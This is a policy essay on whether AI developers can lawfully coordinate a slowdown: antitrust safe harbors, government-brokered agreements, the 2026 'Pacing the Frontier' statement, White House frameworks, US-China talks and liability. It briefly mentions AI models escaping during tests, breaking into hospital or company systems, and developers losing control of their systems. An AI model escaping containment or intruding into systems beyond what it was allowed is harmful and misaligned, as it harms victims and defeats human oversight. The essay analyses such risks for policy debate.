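Felstead wanted new guidelines to explain when a pausing arrangement would receive rule-of-reason treatment. Restoring the guidelines that the agencies withdrew in 2024 would do little for a pause. Those guidelines included "safety zones" for collaborations the agencies were unlikely to challenge, but the zones excluded agreements that were illegal per se. For competition in research, the safety zone also generally required at least three capable, independent research efforts outside the collaboration. A slowdown that every leading developer joined would probably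 fail that test.

In February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC opened a joint public inquiry into possible guidance on collaboration between competitors. According to Felstead, several respondents asked for protection for safety work among AI developers. Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety* had also called on both agencies to clarify their position on collaboration. In mid-November, antitrust experts were still asking for new guidance.

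The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, had voted against withdrawing the old guidelines. In March, Felstead took that vote as a sign that the agency might be willing to replace them. But Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson later doubted the sincerity of AI companies that asked for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions. He could want clear rules for ordinary collaborations and still oppose special treatment for a coordinated AI slowdown.

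### How a 90-day halt could work

Suppose four frontier developers sign up with the same outside auditor under a new law that protects joint halts on certain conditions. They agree in advance on a test of whether a model gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. One developer's new model fails. The auditor tells the other three, and all four stop training models of similar or greater ability for 90 days. They keep selling their existing products and continue their safety research while the first developer investigates the failure and tries to fix it.

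Critics such as the investor David Sacks, whom Hendrix quotes, say that a waiver would let developers form a cartel. Four conditions would make this halt a poor cover for one:

- **An outside auditor.** Only the auditor can decide that a model has failed, using a test it did not design for the occasion. Otherwise, a developer whose new model was running late could declare an emergency and make its rivals wait.
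- **Public notice.** The auditor announces the halt within a few days, naming the test and the companies involved but leaving out anything that would help someone build a weapon. Cartels usually depend on secrecy, and an announcement gives customers and state officials a chance to object.
- **Expiry.** The protection ends after 90 days whether or not the developer has fixed the problem. The law would also need to limit repeat halts, because four in a row would last almost a year.
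- **No exchange of prices or product plans.** The developers communicate about the halt only through the auditor, which tells them what kind of training must stop and for how long. If executives also discuss prices, customers or release dates, they lose the protection.

Even under the last condition, rivals who learn of a failed test can infer that a competitor's next model will probably be late. The auditor could withhold the developer's name, but with only four companies, the others might guess it. Lawmakers could accept that leak because rivals need to know about a failed test to respond to it.

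Expiry helps prevent collusion but makes the halt less safe. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, work would resume only when the model met a safety threshold. Here, the other three developers could resume on day 91 even if nobody understood what had gone wrong. The first developer could lawfully keep its own model on hold for longer, but it would fall behind. As a compromise, a government agency could approve a single extension after reading the auditor's findings, but that would bring back some of the delay and political judgement that a safe harbor was meant to avoid.

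If Congress chose Felstead's amendment instead of full immunity, the companies could still lose a case, but they would pay less. In the earlier subscriber example, which uses invented figures, a three-month halt would cost subscribers $90 million. A successful claim would cost the companies $270 million plus legal fees under existing law, compared with about $90 million plus interest and legal fees under the amendment.

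### What antitrust experts preferred

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about safety coordination, and they answered anonymously. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would be useful. Hardly any wanted Congress to write an exemption specifically for AI.

One contributor said that American antitrust policy had long disfavoured exemptions and that regulating AI directly would be better. Another accepted that the lack of an exemption might discourage useful cooperation, but thought an industry standards body could address safety within existing law. A third wanted prompt business review letters and advisory opinions, and warned that industries had often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. One contributor who favoured such letters wished to be more confident that today's agencies would handle them well.

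One expert thought agencies should not weigh safety benefits against harm to competition, because the Supreme Court's decision in *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids it and the agencies lack the expertise. This expert still preferred guidance to an exemption, since agencies can revise guidance more easily when technology changes. But if the decision does forbid this balancing, agency guidance cannot overturn it, and a developer would need Congress to change the law. Developers relying on guidance would also risk the next administration withdrawing it.

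At least one contributor thought explicit coordination needed an exemption or guidance. The Chamber chose the contributors and did not say how many had replied, so the answers are useful mainly for their reasoning. The contributors' preference for guidance makes most sense for joint testing and similar work, which courts would probably allow anyway. Guidance cannot stop a private lawsuit like *Buist*, which is the greater danger for a joint halt.

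### What happens if a developer cheats

A safe harbor lets developers agree to slow down, but it does not make any of them sign or keep the agreement. In the 90-day example, a developer that secretly resumed training on day 30 would gain 60 days on its rivals without breaking any law. A fifth developer that never signed could keep training throughout. A mandate would legally require both developers to pause for the full 90 days.

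A safe harbor could let developers enforce penalties in the contract between them. Courts generally refuse to enforce promises that violate antitrust law. In *Kaiser Steel v. Mullins* (1982), the Supreme Court let a company resist paying money it had promised to a union's benefit funds by arguing that the promise was illegal. Today, a developer that broke an agreement to pause could try the same argument to avoid the penalty. With a safe harbor, developers could each deposit money with a third party and forfeit it if an auditor caught them cheating.

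The deposit might have to be very large. Suppose a secret 60-day head start is worth $10 billion to a developer, and the auditor has a 50% chance of detecting it. The penalty would have to exceed $20 billion to make cheating unprofitable on average. If better monitoring raised the chance of detection to 90%, a little over $11 billion would be enough. Amodei's embedded evaluators would be inside the company when someone restarted the training run, so they could make a safe harbor much more useful.

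Congress could also withdraw antitrust protection from any developer that cheated. But even if subscribers then won the full $270 million in the earlier example, the developer would lose far less than it gained from a $10 billion advantage.

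## The case for a government-brokered agreement at home and abroad

A safe harbor leaves developers to arrange a slowdown by themselves, and an American one cannot bring in developers in China. A government broker could help with both problems without ordering anyone to slow down. The US government's record in 2026 gives some idea of how well it would fill that role. It brokered two voluntary agreements with AI developers and discussed AI with China's leaders, but none of these efforts limited how fast companies developed AI.

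### What a government can do that companies cannot

Companies planning a joint slowdown need to know how advanced each other's models are, but they keep that information secret. Suppose four developers agree to slow down as soon as any of them has AI that can do most of its own research. If a developer showed its rivals how close it was, it would also reveal how good its next product would be. A government could test all four companies' models and tell the group only whether any of them had reached that point. The Food and Drug Administration already reads unpublished trial results from competing drug companies, and the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to leak them. A private auditor could also keep the developers' secrets, but it would depend on them for its fees.

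Governments also know things that companies do not. A developer deciding whether it can pause for three months without losing its lead has to guess how far behind its foreign rivals are. Intelligence agencies may have a better estimate, and they could give it to every developer at once.

It also helps if the government convenes the talks. A company that proposes a slowdown may look as if it is falling behind, and its lawyers would probably object to the talks. An invitation from the White House solves the problem of appearances but does less to address the lawyers' objections, because encouragement from officials does not protect companies from antitrust claims. Nolan reported in July that, according to experts, developers wanted neutral, government-backed guidance for verifying a slowdown and holding every company to the same rules at the same time.

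The case for a government broker is strongest for international agreements. China would probably want something in return for slowing its own developers, such as the advanced chips that American export controls deny it, and only the US government can relax those controls. A company also could not let Chinese inspectors into its competitors' data centres or demand access to China's.

Officials can start brokering without waiting for Congress, and they can change the terms whenever the companies agree. But any developer can refuse to take part, so brokering works best when the companies already prefer a joint slowdown to a race and mainly doubt that the others would slow down too.

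### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies asked the US government, in a short statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to "support an international effort" to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" as AI takes over more of its own development. They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone.

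Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised the statement, according to the technology site Notebookcheck. A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Of all the signatories on that copy, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. By early August the total had reached 1,324, as the programmer Willison (2026) noted on his blog.

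The signatories were a small minority of each company's staff. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quoted an estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. But the signatories included many of the people who direct the research that a slowdown would restrict, such as Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. Mowshowitz thought SpaceX's AI division was the only conspicuous absence.

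The signatories asked for the tools needed to slow AI development, but not for a slowdown yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. The case for preparing early is that the tools will take time to build. If inspectors need a year to learn how to check what a data centre is doing, a government that waits until the danger is obvious will be a year late.

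The statement does not describe the tools, and the signatories disagreed about what they should look like, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted to begin with more openness at home about frontier training and the internal use of new models. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might urgently need an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban, in the near future.

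Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, called the statement "softpedaling". He objected that "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's hacking incidents to human extinction. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was deliberately ambiguous but thought a blunter statement would have attracted fewer and less important signatures. He is probably right about the signatures, but the ambiguity means a government could satisfy the request by funding some research on verification, without ever deciding when it would use the results.

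OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition after it came out. Anthropic said that its own research on recursive self-improvement pointed to the same need. OpenAI said that AI might "at some point in the future" speed up frontier development so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, so the company was partly endorsing its own wording. The endorsements show that two leading developers wanted the government to prepare for a slowdown, but they don't show that either was ready to accept one.

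Politicians could also read their own preferences into the request. Gottheimer (2026), a Democratic congressman, backed the petition a week later in a press release, *Statement*. He called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road for AI", although the signatories had asked for something closer to diplomacy and engineering.

### The August framework

The White House had begun negotiating with developers before their employees published the statement. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the framework covers, based on classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up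 to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order says this part does not authorise mandatory licensing.

The length of the review was a compromise. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a rejected May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some people in the industry had pushed for 14. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order as the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before deployment.

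Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework, and the White House said on 3 August that it had finished the work on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that it was still unclear whether the text was final. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The public still could not read the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

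People familiar with the framework said it covered only closed models, which stay on the developer's systems. It apparently left out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, including those from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Officials wanted developers to submit models that were almost ready to launch.

During the review, the developer would reportedly keep the model in a secure environment and limit its own employees' access. A company that could not use its newest model would probably do research more slowly for those weeks. But suppose it finishes a model in March, uses it for research until the end of May, submits it for review in June and launches it in July. The review interrupts one month of internal use after the company has had nearly three. Its rivals can keep using their own models throughout, because each company's review happens at a different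 time.

### The restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI

The government used more forceful methods in June. In the middle of the month, the Commerce Department's export control office sent Anthropic a directive that forced it to take its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline, as Gao Ya (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. They were unavailable for several weeks while Anthropic worked with officials to strengthen the models' security. At the end of June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request to a few trusted partners, whom officials approved one by one. The wider launch followed on 9 July.

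The government showed that it could hold back a frontier model quickly, without a new law. But it restricted only products, not training. While Anthropic's newest models were off the market, its competitors could keep selling theirs, and every developer, including Anthropic, could keep building the next generation. Restricting one company at a time affects who leads the race more than how fast it moves. It may also discourage developers from reporting dangerous capabilities, because a developer that does so could lose weeks of sales while a rival that has tested less thoroughly loses nothing.

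These powers can still make brokering more effective, because a broker who can threaten a stubborn company is more likely to get everyone to agree. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that the arrangements were voluntary in name, but a company could not really refuse once the White House decided its model was a security risk. Officials could also use the threat arbitrarily. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the result a "de facto licensing regime", and five Democratic senators asked the White House to explain its standards and the basis for the restrictions on Anthropic.

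| Government action in 2026 | Companies affected | Could they refuse? | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| June export controls | Anthropic | No | Took two models off the market for several weeks |
| June limits on GPT-5.6 | OpenAI | Probably not in practice | Restricted the first users to approved partners |
| August framework | Developers of closed models that meet a secret threshold | Formally, yes | Up to 30 days of government access before release |
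| September accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Yes | Audits and internal safety controls |

Secrecy is a particular problem for a slowdown. A company willing to slow down if its rivals do the same needs good evidence about what they are doing. Under the August framework, the government learns about each company's models, but a developer may not know which of its rivals have submitted a model or what threshold applies. Officials could fix this by telling every participant when a review begins and ends, without describing the model.

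Officials also had trouble deciding who was in charge of AI oversight. Yicai reported in early August that the White House had not given the job to any one department or official, and that the National Cyber Director and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries were leading it together. A company negotiating a slowdown with one of them could not be confident that the others would honour the agreement.

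### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed to what the White House called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls. SpaceX signed, although its AI staff had been absent from the July petition. This is modest evidence that a president can get companies to join a common arrangement, though companies can easily sign a commitment that carries no penalties.

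*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Trump telling reporters, "They're going to be policing each other." If the companies took that literally, it would raise antitrust concerns, because the accord is not a law and gives them no exemption. Outside auditors would be safer because they can check each company separately.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they also set January deadlines for control standards and reviews by their boards. Faisal (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*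 that each company must set up an internal team to monitor its models, but that companies face no penalty for missing the deadlines.

The accord does not restrict training, AI-assisted research or the growth of capabilities, but it could make a later slowdown easier. If the same auditors had access to all the leading developers, they could eventually check whether each had stopped a certain kind of research. But the companies and the White House took more than two months just to set deadlines for hiring the auditors. A broker responding to a sudden jump in AI capabilities would have to move much faster, or have the terms ready in advance, which is what the July signatories had asked for.

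### Talks between the United States and China

After a summit with China in September 2026, the United States announced that the two countries would hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. For example, if an American company's model escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, American officials could explain what had happened before China treated it as an attack.

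Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", while China's account was that both countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

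The commitment Bessent described would be broader than the one Xi and President Biden made in 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it concerns how militaries use AI, and a country could keep it while training more capable models as fast as possible. Neither government has publicly committed to limiting the pace of development. Still, the two leaders' willingness to discuss AI weakens the claim that a deal with China is impossible.

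### What an international agreement would require

The AI Futures Project's Plan A and MIRI's draft treaty both depend on the United States and China, but they would affect AI companies very differently. Plan A would let development continue under what the group calls a "verified slowdown". Thomas Larsen, one of its researchers, told Axios that the transition to superintelligence should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. The treaty behind Plan S, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted for MIRI, would stop dangerous progress but let people keep using today's safe applications.

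| | Plan A | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| **Governments would** | Reach a deal among the major powers, check each other's data centres, and accept that breaking the deal would cost them computing capacity | Lead a coalition that tracks AI chips, monitors how people use them and prohibits dangerous research |
| **Developers would** | Publish how they train frontier models and keep improving them slowly, at roughly the same level as foreign rivals | Stop training above a fixed size and stop research that leads towards superintelligence |
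| **Companies could still** | Develop and sell new frontier models | Sell existing models and train small ones |

The treaty's limits are strict. It would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the July version of the FRONTIER Act. By most outside estimates, OpenAI used about 20 times the treaty's limit to train GPT-4, released in 2023. Governments would also have to find and monitor any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which would affect many universities and small companies far from the frontier. Scher and colleagues wanted low limits because better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given capability.

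The research ban might be even harder to enforce. It would cover work that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, such as finding ways to train powerful models on ordinary computers. A chip inspector would not notice someone developing a better algorithm on a laptop. In the United States, a ban on publishing such algorithms would probably face a constitutional challenge, since a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code.

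Plan A would cost companies less revenue but require governments to cooperate more closely for longer. They would have to keep deciding how fast AI development could safely go as the models improved, and each decision could lead one side to accuse the other of seeking an advantage. Under the draft treaty, they would mostly enforce a fixed limit, although they would eventually have to agree on when to lift it.

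Either plan would also reopen the question of a mandate in the United States. A formal treaty needs the support of two thirds of the senators who vote, and Congress would probably have to pass a law to make private companies comply. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that the political will for their agreement did not yet exist. An informal understanding between the two presidents would be much easier to reach, but the next American president could abandon it.

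### Whether America should slow down before China agrees

Some people who want an agreement with China, including Lifland, think American developers should slow down first, partly to show that the United States is serious. Others would accept a slowdown only if China joined. Axios reported that American companies and policymakers feared that slowing down alone would give China the lead.

This disagreement depends on what China prefers, as the earlier example with two developers shows. Suppose the United States visibly slows down before China decides what to do. If China prefers slowing together to winning alone, it gets 5 by slowing and 4 by racing, so it slows too, and the American move has solved the problem. If China prefers to win alone, it gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing, so it races, and the United States gets 1, its worst outcome. The case for going first is therefore strong if China's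 leaders mainly fear being left behind, and weak if they are determined to lead.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that Americans may have misunderstood China's priorities, and that the idea of a race has damaged international cooperation. If so, American restraint could remove one of China's reasons to hurry. Sceptics can reply that a pause could put American developers at a disadvantage even if China's leaders are not racing for superintelligence. Several Chinese companies release models close to the American frontier and would have commercial reasons to overtake a paused competitor.

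The history of nuclear testing supports both sides. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume, and began a large series of tests almost immediately. The United States did not resume testing in the atmosphere until April 1962. People who want China to commit first can cite this as evidence that a rival can use an informal pause to prepare.

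In June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Less than two months later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Kennedy's announcement was only part of the reason, since the three countries had already agreed to hold new talks. But the announcement put little at risk, because he could order new tests if the Soviet Union carried any out.

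American developers could make a similar offer by slowing down for a fixed period and extending the slowdown only if China's developers also slowed down. If China refused, the American developers would lose much less than they would in an open-ended pause. The offer would be weaker than Kennedy's in one important way, because other countries could detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere from far away, while a company can train a model inside an ordinary-looking data centre. Those who want China to agree first would therefore say that inspections have to come before any slowdown.

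Supporters of an American first step reasonably reply that China has little reason to accept inspections in exchange for American restraint if the US government cannot make its own companies hold back. In 2026 the government could keep individual products off the market, but it had said the June order gave it no power to require licences for developing models, and its broader agreements were voluntary. Testing a monitored slowdown at home would show China that the United States could keep its side of a deal, and would give American inspectors practice before they tried to inspect anyone else.

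Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thought the United States and China would be enough to begin with, because other countries would follow if both made a commitment. A deal between two governments is far easier to negotiate than one among dozens. But a small country with enough chips could host a developer that wanted to escape the limits, so the United States and China would soon need to bring other countries in or stop selling them chips.

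## The case against asking the state for help

Officials, executives and scholars opposed the help developers asked for in 2026, and their reasons often conflict. Some think a company that wants to slow down should simply do it. Others fear the government would end up protecting a cartel or keeping new competitors out. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argued for stronger government oversight but thought it a mistake to let AI companies shape it.

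### Slowing down without permission

David Sacks, who was the White House's AI czar until March 2026 and now helps lead President Trump's council of science advisers, answered Amodei's September essay almost immediately. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks told the two companies to slow down but to stop seeking an antitrust waiver or a government approval process. He argued that because they were the frontier, the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". He told Bloomberg that making products safe was a company's basic duty, and that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be bargaining over it.

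A developer that thinks its next model may be catastrophic can stop training it without a new law or an antitrust waiver. Sacks also called the industry a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic. If he is right, two companies that watch each other closely might both slow down without discussing it. The employees who signed the July statement had already faced a similar complaint, that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, said the complaint had merit.

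The difficulty with Sacks's advice is that an agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI not to build a product would be the kind of agreement that Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers. A presidential adviser cannot protect the companies from lawsuits by states or subscribers. The *Buist* plaintiffs sued less than a week after Sacks gave the advice.

If Sacks meant that each company should slow down separately, the benefit is limited. Suppose a developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival and cuts its speed by half. The rival catches up after six months, when the best model is only as advanced as it would have been after three months without the slowdown. The frontier then advances at the rival's speed, so the total delay is three months. Stopping completely would cause the same delay, but the leader would lose its place sooner. A company that slows down alone can therefore delay the frontier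 only once, by about the length of its lead. The delay might be a little longer if the rival depends on copying the leader's methods.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed government action more broadly. "We don't need any new laws. We don't need new regulations," he said at a conference on 15 September, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*. In August he had said that developers should pace themselves if they felt out of control, according to Dina (2026) in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*. Later in September he went further, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut down* (2026). His view makes the people who run a system, and know it best, responsible for it.

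Relying on developers to stop on their own only works if they recognise the problem. Suppose five developers have each lost control of their systems, and each has an independent 90% chance of noticing and shutting down. The chance that at least one carries on is still about 41%. The developers that stop will tend to be the most careful, and those that carry on will tend to be overconfident. Amodei, speaking at the same conference as Huang, imagined a carmaker that believes it has the best safety record and hears that a rival has had trouble with its brakes. He wanted companies in that position to check their own records.

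Huang and Amodei also disagree about the danger. Huang told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero. He wanted AI development to go "as fast as we can", although Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown* reports that he opposed releasing unsafe products to go faster. Sacks thought the fears were "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). Someone who accepts these estimates has little reason to support a joint slowdown, however well a government designs it. Huang also has a commercial interest, because Nvidia sells the chips developers use to train models.

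Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, supports some regulation but said his company's cooperation with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had not needed a waiver. This is plausible if they were working on safety tests or sharing incident reports, which Miller and others think existing law leaves room for. But it does not show that the companies could agree to stop training without legal risk. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior American official wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. That might reassure a company already sharing test results, but it would not be enough for one about to sign an agreement to pause.

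### Product liability as an alternative

Sacks argued that product liability and market pressure already discipline developers. Product liability lets people injured by a defective product recover their losses from its maker. A company that expects to pay for the harm its models cause has a reason to make them safer, and no official has to decide how fast AI should advance. Liability could also slow a race. In the earlier two-developer example, racing stops being the better choice once its expected legal cost exceeds 1, as it would with a fine.

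This idea has supporters across American politics. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, wrote that AI companies should answer for unsafe models and could face civil or even criminal cases. Sacks said he agreed with her. Josh Marshall, a liberal journalist who plainly dislikes Sacks, wrote in Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* that liability is a key issue. He sees the history of big technology companies as largely one of harms they imposed on others without properly paying for them.

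Liability suits some of the harm that AI has already done. When models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026, the victims were identifiable and a court could have estimated their losses. It works much less well when the harm exceeds what the developer can pay. If $p$ is the probability of a disaster, $H$ the harm it would do and $V$ the most the developer could pay, then

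$$\text{expected liability} = p \cdot \min(H, V)$$

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage, and its developer could pay at most $500 billion before going bankrupt. The expected harm is $50 billion, but the developer's expected liability is only $5 billion. If a delay costing $20 billion would remove the risk, it would benefit society but leave the developer's shareholders worse off. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. If a disaster killed everyone, the developer would face no liability at all, because nobody would be left to sue.

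Governments could reduce the problem by making developers buy insurance. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has also proposed that courts award extra damages after a small accident if it shows that the developer had been risking a much larger one. Both ideas would make developers pay something for risks they could never fully cover. But compulsory insurance requires new legislation, and Weil's proposal requires judges or legislators to expand the law of damages, so liability strong enough to slow the race would also need help from the state.

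Another gap in existing American law is that product liability generally applies to products that a company sells or distributes, while much of the concern about recursive self-improvement is about models that developers use internally. Victims of an accident inside a laboratory could still sue for negligence, but they would have to prove that the developer had been careless. Courts are also still working out when software counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot go ahead.

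Constantin compares Sacks's position with the EU's new rules, which from 9 December 2026 treat standalone software as a product under strict liability. Claimants must show that the software was defective and caused their loss, but not that the developer was careless. The rules cover death, injury and damage to property or data, and only individuals can claim, so a hospital could not use them to recover the cost of a cyberattack. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so Europe is combining liability with regulation rather than relying on liability alone.

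Sacks had a better argument against an approval process that "supersedes product liability", because government approval sometimes blocks lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that patients generally could not use state law to challenge the safety of a medical device that federal regulators had approved through their strictest process. But whether approval blocks lawsuits depends on the wording of the law. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a patient sue a drug company even though regulators had approved the drug's label. Congress could write an AI law that expressly preserves lawsuits, as Amodei asked in November.

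The two men agree more than their argument in September suggests. Sacks opposed a waiver and an approval process, but he told Bloomberg that transparency and auditing standards would be a good idea if the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected to exempting AI companies from liability. Such an exemption would stop people from suing over harm caused by a model. An antitrust waiver would block claims that developers had agreed not to compete, but people harmed by a model could still sue. Someone can therefore agree with Bessent and still support an antitrust waiver.

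### Cartels and captured regulators

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules protect the industry instead of the public. In *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (The Patriot Post, 2026), the columnist Erick Erickson gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier. He thinks Anthropic is attempting something similar. He also discloses that he asked Anthropic's own model, Claude, to put the case together, and that it wrote nearly all of the column.

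FTC chair Andrew Ferguson put the argument more sharply on 15 September. He said that when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, "all of my alarm bells go off" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought such companies wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

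Granting both requests is more worrying than granting either alone. If companies have an exemption but no protection from new competitors, outsiders could win customers when those companies agree to hold back their products. If regulation keeps outsiders away but the existing companies still compete, customers keep some of the benefits of competition. With both, the leading companies could restrict development together without fearing that a newcomer would take their customers. Law360 reported that by October the Trump administration was describing the companies' request as "moat-digging", meaning building lasting protection against competitors.

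Smaller developers have the most to lose if the leading companies shape the rules. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, lists Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses, among the industry's critics. Some critics believe the leading companies designed their proposals partly to strengthen their position against smaller rivals, including OpenAI's call on 21 September for international technical standards led by the United States. The leaders can meet a standard at almost no extra cost if it requires tests they already run. Karpf made the same complaint about Amodei, who wanted the government to require testing and auditing practices that Anthropic had already adopted.

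Fixed costs also favour large companies. A $20 million annual audit would cost a developer 0.1% of its annual revenue if that revenue were $20 billion, but 20% if it were $100 million. Erickson contrasted this with liability, which grows with what a product does. Lawmakers can exempt small developers, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act did by covering only models that took an enormous amount of computing power to train. But a growing company would then face the costs when it crossed the threshold and began to challenge the leaders, so an exemption would only reduce Ferguson's problem.

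Whether the leaders would gain from a slowdown depends on its design. Suppose the leading developer is four months ahead of a challenger.

| Rule | Likely effect on the leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| Every developer works at half speed | Grows, because the challenger needs eight months to reach the leader's current position |
| Every developer stops at the same level of capability | Shrinks, because the challenger can catch up |
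| Each developer waits before using a new model in research | Probably shrinks, because the leader usually has to wait first |
| Every developer pays for the same audits | Grows, because the cost is a larger burden on a smaller company |

Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would be an odd choice for a company that only wanted to protect its lead. His proposed audits fit that motive better. The companies might also like a slowdown because it would save money. Erickson reported that OpenAI was on track to lose about $14 billion in 2026. If the leading developers all spent less on training, each could cut costs without losing customers to the others, which is a common reason for companies to form a cartel.

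A rule can be right even if the companies that propose it would profit from it. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that both Baptists and bootleggers support laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the laws close the legal shops. A voter can't tell from the bootleggers' profits whether the law is good. Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies also wanted binding AI safety standards, and neither competes with Cohere. If officials rejected every rule that a leading developer supported, such a developer could block any rule by endorsing it. Officials would do better to check details such as where a threshold falls and whether the company proposing the rule already complies with it.

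### Whether a narrow exemption would still protect a cartel

A halt like the one described earlier, with an outside auditor, public notice and a 90-day limit, would still be an agreement between competitors to hold back products, though those conditions would make it hard to use for profit. If the law put no new burdens on other companies, challengers could keep working during the halt and catch up, so Ferguson's worry about entrenched incumbents would mostly disappear. But the halt would also do less for safety. Requiring challengers to stop too would make it safer, but would bring back the concern about rules that hold them down.

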